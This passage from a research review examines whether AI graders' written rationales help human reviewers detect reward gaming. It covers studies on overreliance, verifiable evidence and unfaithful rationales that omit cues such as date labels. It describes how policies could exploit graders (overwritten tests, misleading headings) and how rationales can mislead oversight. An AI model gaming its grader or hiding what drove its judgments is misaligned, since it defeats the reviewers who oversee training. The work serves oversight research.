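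This exception suggests that explanations are less dangerous when people can see for themselves that the AI is wrong. A programmer who opens the file may be able to see a crude exploit, such as a redefined test function. But reviewers don't normally get the feedback that these participants had. Nobody tells them afterward which of the outputs they accepted were gamed, so they may go on trusting a grader that has already missed many exploits.

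Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce blind trust by having the AI argue against itself. When its confidence was below a threshold, it highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer as well as for its own. On both review tasks, seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell below the threshold, so people saw counterevidence for nearly all of them. They agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to work out the right one. A gamed output might not trigger this kind of warning at all, because the warning depends on low confidence, and a policy that has learned to win high scores may also make its grader highly confident.

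### Explanations of a model that relies on a shortcut

Many AI mistakes come from something unusual in a particular case, such as a beer review that praises the brewery but criticizes the beer. Gaming depends on a lasting flaw in the grader, which rewards an irrelevant feature wherever it appears. Two explainable-AI studies are closer to gaming because the researchers trained models to rely on an irrelevant cue and then tested whether explanations would expose it. The model corresponds to the grader and the cue to the exploit, but neither study included a policy learning to produce more of the cue.

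Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that each of three conditions, including pneumonia, had caused the failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also received explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

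The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to whether a patient has pneumonia. These explanations exposed the flaw, at least to someone who understood what the colors meant.

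| AI assistance | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%), without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced that loss by only an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2, so they could have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or made the loss slightly worse.

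This is good evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect people from a biased model, but weaker evidence that explanations raise misplaced trust. If the heatmaps had simply made clinicians more willing to accept predictions, those who saw them should have done worse with the biased model than those who didn't. The estimate suggests they did slightly better.

Optimists can also fairly reply that these explanations were heatmaps rather than text. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not why. The clinician has to recognize that the bright area is bone, infer that the model is responding to age and realize that this makes its prediction worthless. The sentence "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would be much easier to challenge. A grader that wrote such sentences would be more useful to a reviewer than these heatmaps were, if the sentences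 were faithful.

### Finding a flaw without knowing what to look for

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) asked people to judge the model itself, rather than individual cases as the clinicians did. This is closer to discovering that a grader has a flaw. The researchers trained some image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, which was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one medical task, for example, a particular hospital's tag appeared on every hand X-ray from one age group in the training data. The researchers counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to an image from another group switched the model's prediction to the group associated with the cue more than 85% of the time.

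In the user study, 200 people examined a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible irrelevant cues. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

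| What participants saw | Sound model, uninformed | Flawed model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for how much the model relies on named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for uninformed participants, because no group clearly rejected the flawed model. Among informed participants, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected it. This is a serious result for gaming because the exploits that most need discovering are the ones nobody has thought of, whereas a reviewer who already knows about an exploit can search for it.

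The median ratings favor explanations slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the flawed model a 3, one point below the sound model, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. In these two conditions, explanations seem to have created some appropriate doubt, contrary to what the skeptics predict. A rating of 3 alone would not stop a deployment, but it might prompt someone to investigate. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, and the informed participants without explanations rated the flawed model above the sound one, which suggests that a one-point difference may not mean much.

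The researchers also compared the explanations directly, without human participants, and found two problems that more careful reading would not solve. Heatmaps often highlighted the planted cue even when the model did not rely on it, so a user who treated every highlighted cue as a warning would also reject sound models. And when the input did not contain the cue, the explanations gave no reliable sign that the model was flawed. To find the flaw, a user would have to examine an image that contained the cue and think to ask why it was important. Similarly, a grader's rationales for honest outputs may look normal to a reviewer even if the grader would reward an exploit.

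*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation could reveal a cue that users do not know about, and argues that some kinds may be effective. A better score would show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a person would notice it and act on it. The example of the clinicians who saw highlighted bones suggests that many would not.

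### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but better than people without AI, by 0.64. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, still finds that the combination does worse than the better of the two, now by 0.35.

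Neither comparison quite fits a reviewer who is looking for gaming. If the grader gave high scores to all the outputs under review, it caught none of the gamed ones on its own, and even a poor reviewer can improve on that. A developer wants to know whether the reviewer catches more with the score and the rationale than with the score alone. Vaccaro and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing results with and without explanations. They found that explanations had no significant effect on performance, and suggested that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

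*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a separate experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps brought accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

But the average would also be close to zero if explanations helped in some settings and hurt in others, as they did on the book reviews and beer reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute nearly 98% of the variation in their main results to real differences between the experiments rather than chance. They could explain only part of that variation, and they suspect that factors such as explanations and the type of AI interact in ways they had too few studies to detect. Their result therefore gives little support to a general claim that explanations help, but it doesn't rule out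 that particular kinds of explanation do.

There are hints that explanations can improve people's judgment of an AI, and not just make them more willing to accept its answers. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a study in which participants tried to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with an AI. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 on average if they saw an explanation and by 0.056 if they did not. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and by 0.296 without one. Confidence moved further in the right direction with explanations in both cases, but the standard errors were large, and the researchers say they would need more participants to confirm the pattern.

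Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. They illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI's answer.

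If that is right, rationales should be least risky where a reviewer could have judged the output without help, as a programmer could with the overwritten tests. They are riskier for an invented derivation in a field the reviewer barely knows, where the grader's reasons may be the only part of the material the reviewer can follow. Developers also have the strongest motive to use an AI grader for such work, because qualified human graders are scarce.

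Most of the explanations in these studies only marked parts of an input, so optimists can still object that a written rationale differs because it makes claims people can test. The LSAT questions weaken this objection, since participants read written arguments and still followed the AI more often when it was wrong. However, a person wrote those arguments to make each answer sound convincing, and the arguments included no evidence beyond the question itself.

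## The case that only checkable evidence helps

A third view is that a rationale helps people catch errors to the extent that it makes the verdict easier to check, for example by pointing to a specific line. On this view, a rationale that doesn't, such as praise for a clear structure, mostly increases trust, and both optimists and skeptics overlook how different these kinds of rationale are.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the idea with a maze. An AI says the maze has a path from entrance to exit. A person who sees only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, and solve the maze themselves only if it does. The pair can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

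Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two highlighted passages. The first, from a trusted source, gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, which settles where he was born. The second is a film critic's praise for the special effects, which an AI has highlighted to show that the review is positive. The critic goes on to call the film terrible, so someone who reads only the highlights will accept a wrong verdict. Explanations like the second rarely expose errors, because an AI can have a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer. It can also have a bad reason for a correct answer, and a reader who notices may reject the answer too. Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to work out the answer from scratch.

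To support the argument, Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 cases, they judge that the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, the person and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they did beat it, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five cases, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair beat both the person and the AI alone. However, Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the explanations, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the division may look cleaner than it is. The pattern would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations before seeing the results.

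Verification can also work in only one direction. A legal path proves that a maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a single line can show that a program games its tests, but not that a program is honest. A rationale for a score of 9 has to support the claim that the program is honest, so even a very specific one leaves most of the checking undone. A critique that names a flaw is easier to check, provided that the grader has noticed the flaw.

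Comparisons are even harder to check. Fok and Weld suggest that when someone asks which of three exits is nearest, a drawing of the path to one exit won't help much, but drawings of the shortest paths to all three would. By the same reasoning, a rationale that describes only the winning output does little to help a reviewer check whether it deserved to win.

Their argument covers single decisions and explicitly excludes audits and debugging. For a single decision, they consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant. A pointer to line 12 is useful even if the grader based its score on something else. Someone who wants to know whether the grader itself is faulty may instead need an accurate account of how it reached its scores, even if that account doesn't help with any particular output.

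### Making checks cheaper or better rewarded

Skeptics can reply that people won't check explanations even when they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice that depends on effort and reward. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people will sometimes do neither and accept the AI's answer. They should check more often when the explanation saves them a lot of work or when a correct answer is worth more to them.

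The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 crowd workers. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them reachable, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted the wrong answers.

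On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, which take much longer to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had predicted an improvement on medium mazes too, so an explanation may have to save a lot of effort before it changes behavior. When the researchers replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people had to trace the directions through the maze themselves, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. This is mild evidence against the stronger skeptical claim, since an explanation that was hard to use didn't make people more trusting.

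In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, each participant solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate.

These results show that overreliance can be avoided, but the experiments made errors unusually easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used what they call "perfect" explanations, so every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. A grader that has missed the overwritten tests won't highlight line 12, so its rationale would not show the reader the error.

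### Catches per hour

How much a rationale helps a reviewer depends heavily on which passage it cites. Suppose 10% of the outputs in a queue are gamed. A reviewer can spend ten minutes on each output without a rationale, or one minute checking only the passage the rationale cites.

| Type of check | Outputs per hour | Gamed outputs among them | Share found | Catches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
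| Whole output, ten minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Named passage, one minute, right place | 60 | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Named passage, one minute, wrong place | 60 | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |

If the rationale points to the right passage, the reviewer catches more than eight times as many gamed outputs per hour as with no rationale, but misses a larger share of the gamed outputs. If gaming has fooled the grader and the rationale points to a harmless passage, the reviewer catches slightly fewer than with no rationale.

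Quick checks need to find only 6% of gamed outputs to match slow ones in catches per hour, so they will usually do better on that measure. But catches per hour is the right measure only when the queue is too long for anyone to finish. Suppose instead that the reviewer must clear 1,000 outputs, 100 of them gamed. Slow checks take 167 hours and find 60. Quick checks take 17 hours and find 50 if the rationales point to the right places. If they don't, quick checks find only 5, and the reviewer approves the other 95 gamed outputs after apparently checking every one.

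The reviewer may also draw the wrong conclusion about the whole training run. A reviewer who believes that quick checks find half of all gamed outputs, but catches only 0.3 an hour, will estimate that 1% of outputs are gamed when the true figure is 10%. Few catches could mean that the policy rarely games the grader or that the rationales are misleading the reviewer. Slow checks on a random sample would help tell these apart, because their success doesn't depend on the rationale.

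A user study in *HoT* (2025) shows this tradeoff. The researchers had language models highlight the key facts in a question and the places where their answer used those facts. They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them. With highlights, the average time per answer fell from 62 to 47 seconds. The students' accuracy on correct answers rose from 78.8% to 84.5%, but their accuracy on wrong answers fell from 72.2% to 54.8%.

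If one answer in ten were wrong and the students kept up the same speeds and accuracy, they would catch about 4.2 wrong answers an hour with or without the highlights. The highlights would let them get through more answers, but they would miss 45% of the wrong ones, up from 28%. Their sensitivity (d′) also falls, from about 1.39 to 1.14, so the highlights made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept them. Faster checking is therefore not enough to make an explanation safe. The highlights drew attention to the facts that an answer used, but an answer can reason badly from the right facts.

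The wrong pointer can do even more damage when the checker is an AI. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked models to find errors in step-by-step solutions to physics problems. When the researchers replaced the true reference answer with the solution's own wrong answer, the rate at which seven models flagged the solutions fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the rate with no reference answer. A false answer key influences a checker more strongly than a rationale that names an irrelevant passage, and these checkers were not human. Still, the result makes it plausible that misdirecting reviewers could be worse than giving them no help.

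### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues gave the most direct test of whether people do better with evidence than with an AI's conclusions. Their raters judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. To help them, the researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict, using the size of the majority as the AI's confidence. Specially trained raters had already supplied the correct label for each of the 1,918 sentences.

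The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and crowd workers on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better than the AI. The researchers wanted to give people these 280 sentences and let the AI decide the rest, so they tested which kind of help would be most useful to people on the 280.

The experiment had ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help. Eight groups saw some or all of the AI's output, ranging from the search results alone to everything, including its confidence. The tenth group saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The table shows three of these conditions. Its last two columns treat the AI as the grader, so a hit means the rater disagreed with a wrong verdict and a false alarm means the rater disagreed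 with a right one, whether or not the rater saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The 45% follows from the other two accuracy rates in its row. One figure caption in the paper lists unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical results give 67.3%, which also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

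Search results with quoted evidence were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The quotes came from a run of the AI that had reached the majority verdict, so when the AI was wrong, people saw quotes from a run that had reached the wrong conclusion. These quotes may have done no detectable harm because some of them contained the information needed to reach the right one.

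Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The values of d′ and c, which are rough because they pool all the raters, may explain why overall accuracy barely improved. Compared with no help, the fuller display hardly changed people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) but made them much more willing to go along with the AI (c). Evidence alone did more to improve that ability and less to increase their willingness to go along.

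In the other conditions, people who saw only the search results did no better than unaided people, so the AI's selection of quotes seems to have been useful. A verdict and confidence score, even without any reasoning, made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who saw the two opposing write-ups were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest accuracy of any condition, though not significantly below the unaided group. They didn't overrely on the AI, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. The researchers point out that this display had twice as much text as the next longest, and that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Raters may also have ignored the display, so the result is weak evidence about other two-sided designs.

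The harm from reasoning with judgments is better established than the benefit from evidence. The drop in accuracy on the AI's mistakes was large and very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, and it was the best of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be almost one in five. People given evidence alone were also not significantly more accurate overall than people given evidence with reasoning and judgments.

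Two other studies support the contrast. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with retrieved passages, a ChatGPT explanation, or neither. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it judged the claim correctly 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had the passages and 49% for those who had neither.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check facts an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% were false. Some participants had the full article, some had three paragraphs selected by a keyword search, and some had a language model's explanation. Both kinds of help made people faster than the full article did. Participants with the paragraphs judged the facts about as well as those with the article, but those with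 explanations missed more errors. The model had been told to justify every answer, including the false ones, so its explanations are a reasonable proxy for a fooled grader's rationales. The researchers suggest that the full article may still be best for checking more complex answers.

### Practice, bonuses and time

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of their experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience checking facts. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%. Search results and quoted evidence no longer produced a significant gain. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

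This matters for anyone reviewing a long training run, because they will also become practiced. These raters still got about a quarter of their judgments wrong, so they had plenty of room to improve, but the AI's quotes may have mostly shown them what they could now find themselves. The AI's conclusions could still mislead them. A developer who tests a display on new reviewers and then uses it for months could therefore keep it long after it has stopped helping.

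The researchers also tried a bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% of their judgments right. Unaided raters' accuracy on sentences that the AI had got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%, so the money apparently made them try harder. But the bonus did not significantly reduce the harm from showing reasoning and judgments. Effort probably helped more in the maze experiments because anyone who follows a highlighted path carefully will see it cross a wall, whereas someone who carefully reads a mistaken argument about an unfamiliar subject may just understand the argument better.

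Every kind of help also increased the average time raters spent on a sentence, which the theory that evidence works by making checks quicker doesn't predict. Quoted evidence took longer than some of the other displays, and the researchers suggest that people opened and read the linked pages. If so, the evidence encouraged more thorough checking, which is a different benefit from the one in the catches-per-hour example. Irons and colleagues found a time saving, perhaps because the alternative in their study was to search a whole article. Similarly, a rationale is most likely to save time on long outputs, such as a large program or a research report.

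### Evidence that people don't open

Line numbers and quotations in a grader's rationale could reassure reviewers who never look them up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Checking may have revealed problems with the citations, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check.

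How often people check sources seems to depend on how easy it is to do so. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 crowd workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research, and they could open the AI's two source documents in the same window. Participants rated this evidence as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. In an early trial without a time limit, people focused so much on the documents that they often ignored the AI, so the researchers redesigned the task to prevent this.

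However, participants used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. Adding evidence to a persuasive rationale may therefore not be enough, because the people most at risk of overreliance may be the least likely to open the evidence. This is a reason to show the evidence first or leave out the AI's conclusions.

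### Evidence that a policy could have written

Evidence probably looked safer in this fact-checking task than it would be in a training run. The sentences came from ordinary chatbot answers, and nobody had trained Gemini to get false ones past this fact-checker. The raters also worked on sentences where the AI had low confidence, and a system that sends people only such cases would never show them gamed outputs that the grader was confident about.

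The quotations were also unusually trustworthy. A program checked that each one appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI could choose an unhelpful passage but couldn't invent one. The researchers told raters that the quotes were guaranteed to come from the web pages. Just as important, the chatbot whose sentences the raters were checking hadn't written those pages.

A policy often produces much of the material that its grader can quote, and a quotation from that output shows only that the policy wrote those words. For example, a grader could quote word for word from the test log of the program with the overwritten tests. The quotation would pass the same kind of check, even though the policy's code controls what appears in the log. To catch the exploit, the reviewer needs the code, or the result of running the original tests in a copy that the policy can't change. For an invented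 derivation, the reviewer would need an independent calculation, and for a research report with false claims, the original source.

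## Does the rationale state what drove the score?

The optimistic case depends partly on rationales revealing a grader's weaknesses, such as a habit of giving high marks whenever a test log reports success. Rationales can do this only if they state what actually drove the score. If the grader relies on the log but writes about clear structure and sensible variable names, the rationale gives the reader no sign of the weakness.

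Reading a rationale is a poor way to judge whether it is faithful, because an invented reason can sound as sensible as the real one. AI readers have the same difficulty. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three language models rate whether the reasons in AI-written explanations of denied requests were true. They gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

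### Changing a cue that should not matter

To test whether rationales are faithful, researchers change a cue that should not affect the verdict, such as a label giving an answer's date, and leave the answers unchanged. If the verdicts change, the cue influenced them, and the researchers then count how many rationales mention it.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The graders compared 100 pairs of explanations written for Reddit users and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing the better text and briefly giving a reason. They saw each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. For labels saying that a text was new (2025) or old (1950), the researchers calculated

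shift = P(first text chosen | first "new", second "old") − P(first text chosen | first "old", second "new")

GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled "new" and 42% of the time when it was labeled "old", a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. Author labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on explanations by 18 points toward a "human expert" over an "unknown source", and Gemini's verdicts on stories by 22 points toward a human over a language model. None of the rationales mentioned a label, and they instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

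Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a shift of 30 points means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts depended on the labels. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

A grader can be right to prefer a newer answer, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but its rationale is still unfaithful if it leaves out the date. The experiment made this omission more likely, because the prompt told graders to consider correctness and clarity. It also told them to give their verdict before their reason, so the written reason can't have caused the verdict.

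Many graders write their reasons first, and what they write seems to affect their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that graders became less consistent when they gave a verdict without first writing an explanation. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a grader that reached its decision in its reasoning and then only copied it into the verdict. However, such reasoning can still omit whatever pushed it toward that verdict.

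### Graders that do mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some of the results. Positive shifts favor the label listed first.

| Grader | Labels | Texts | Shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
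| Claude 3 Haiku | New / old | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | New / old | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New / old | Explanations | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | New / old | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated / uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Black / white author | Explanations | −3 | 46% |

Despite the paper's title, Gemma's and Qwen's rationales often mentioned dates and education when the task was to compare explanations. The date still influenced their verdicts when the rationales mentioned it. On stories, at most 5% of their rationales mentioned dates, although the dates shifted their verdicts by about 30 points. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any grader, and no rationale mentioned them.

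Someone who audited Qwen by reading its rationales could therefore wrongly conclude that the ethnicity labels shifted its judgments more than the education labels did. Qwen mentioned ethnicity much more often when comparing explanations than it mentioned education when comparing stories. But the ethnicity labels produced almost no net shift, while the education labels produced the largest shift in the study.

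These percentages include rationales for verdicts that didn't depend on the label, which may have been accurate in omitting it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting mentions only where the decision changed. It studied seven models deciding on job applications, loans and university admissions. Another model suggested factors that might influence these decisions, and the researchers added or removed each one. They called a factor's influence hidden if it significantly changed decisions but the deciding model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

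Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it described the applicant's debt ratio as an insurmountable concern in one rationale and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A reviewer who checked the debt ratio would find it correct both times, and would have to compare the two rationales to see that something else drove the decision. But when one model omitted a factor, other models had often cited it.

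### Cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, give a more formal version of this test. They call a grader cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue affects neither its verdicts nor its explanations:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

X is the text under evaluation, C is the cue, r is the verdict and e is the explanation. The function φ measures a property of the explanation, such as how closely its language matches a label. The first equation means that the cue doesn't change the probability of any verdict, and the second means that it doesn't change the average value of φ.

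Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A grader could pass every test with date and author labels and still write unfaithful rationales, for example if it gives high scores whenever the log reports success but always credits the program's clear structure. A grader that favors newer answers and gives this as the reason in its rationales is not cue-invariant, but those rationales are faithful.

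The researchers tested five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as graders of paired summaries. In most tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither was better. The researchers presented the summaries with no labels, with correct or swapped labels for the kind of system that had written each one, or with an impressive but meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, they gave the graders swapped labels and then the correct ones, and the graders changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time after the correction.

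The explanations also changed when the verdicts stayed the same. The average difference was between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these values are hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, they would mean that the two explanations had roughly opposite meanings, which seems unlikely when both defend the same verdict.

The researchers then had the graders write notes with quotations before scoring, and forbade them to change the notes afterward. This cut the share of verdicts that changed after the correction to 5–22%. Part of the improvement may have come from caution, since these graders called most of the equivalent pairs a tie. Telling graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency didn't help, with 76–82% of verdicts still changing. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, this list of criteria made explanations more likely to present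 the padding as a merit (48–70%, compared with 30–55% under a plain prompt). A rubric may therefore help a grader justify a superficial preference in terms of legitimate criteria. The results are reported without confidence intervals, and larger graders may behave differently.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A grader can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons, since a guess between two responses is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In mathematics, by contrast, the researchers found that models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

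In one example, a response about the French Revolution contained historical errors. The grader correctly preferred the other response, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the one it preferred was better structured.

A critique counted as "flawed" if another AI model judged that it had too little in common with the main points of the human one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison, this method agreed with the researchers' own labels on 92% of 49 examples. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, without the comparison, Gemini agreed on only 73%. The method could still penalize a grader for finding a real fault that the human missed.

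A flawed critique can still be faithful. The grader may really have preferred the other response because of its structure. The rationale would then accurately describe a bad way to grade, which is what someone looking for the grader's weaknesses needs.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to gaming. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. One response exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the other response, and o3 cited these two faults. But o3-mini cited the winner's emoji, its labeled options and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", and didn't check the ads' length. If those reasons drove its choice, a policy could get o3-mini to prefer its ads by adding the heading to ads of any length, and a reviewer could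 learn this from the rationale.

### Rewarding graders for their reasons

The same researchers tried to improve graders by rewarding their reasons as well as their verdicts. They used GPT-5 to split each human rationale into separate reasons, and had another model match these one-to-one with the reasons on the grader's list. The reward was

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 if the grader's verdict matches the human's and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is higher when the grader finds more of the human reasons and puts them nearer the top of its list. At each matched reason, the researchers calculate the share of the grader's reasons up to that point that match human ones. They add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons.

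Suppose a person gave four reasons, and the grader's first and third reasons match two of them. Counting from the top of the grader's list, the fraction of reasons that match is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so R_rationale is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. The formula multiplies the rewards for the verdict and the rationale, so the total is zero if the verdict is wrong or no reasons match. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a milder version, in which any right verdict earns 1 and a sound critique adds a bonus.

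The combined reward produced better graders than a reward for verdicts alone. For the larger of two models, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of graders. A policy trained with the improved grader also scored higher on creative writing, 69% compared with 62%. The next table shows what happened to the graders' reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for verdicts and reasons |
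|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
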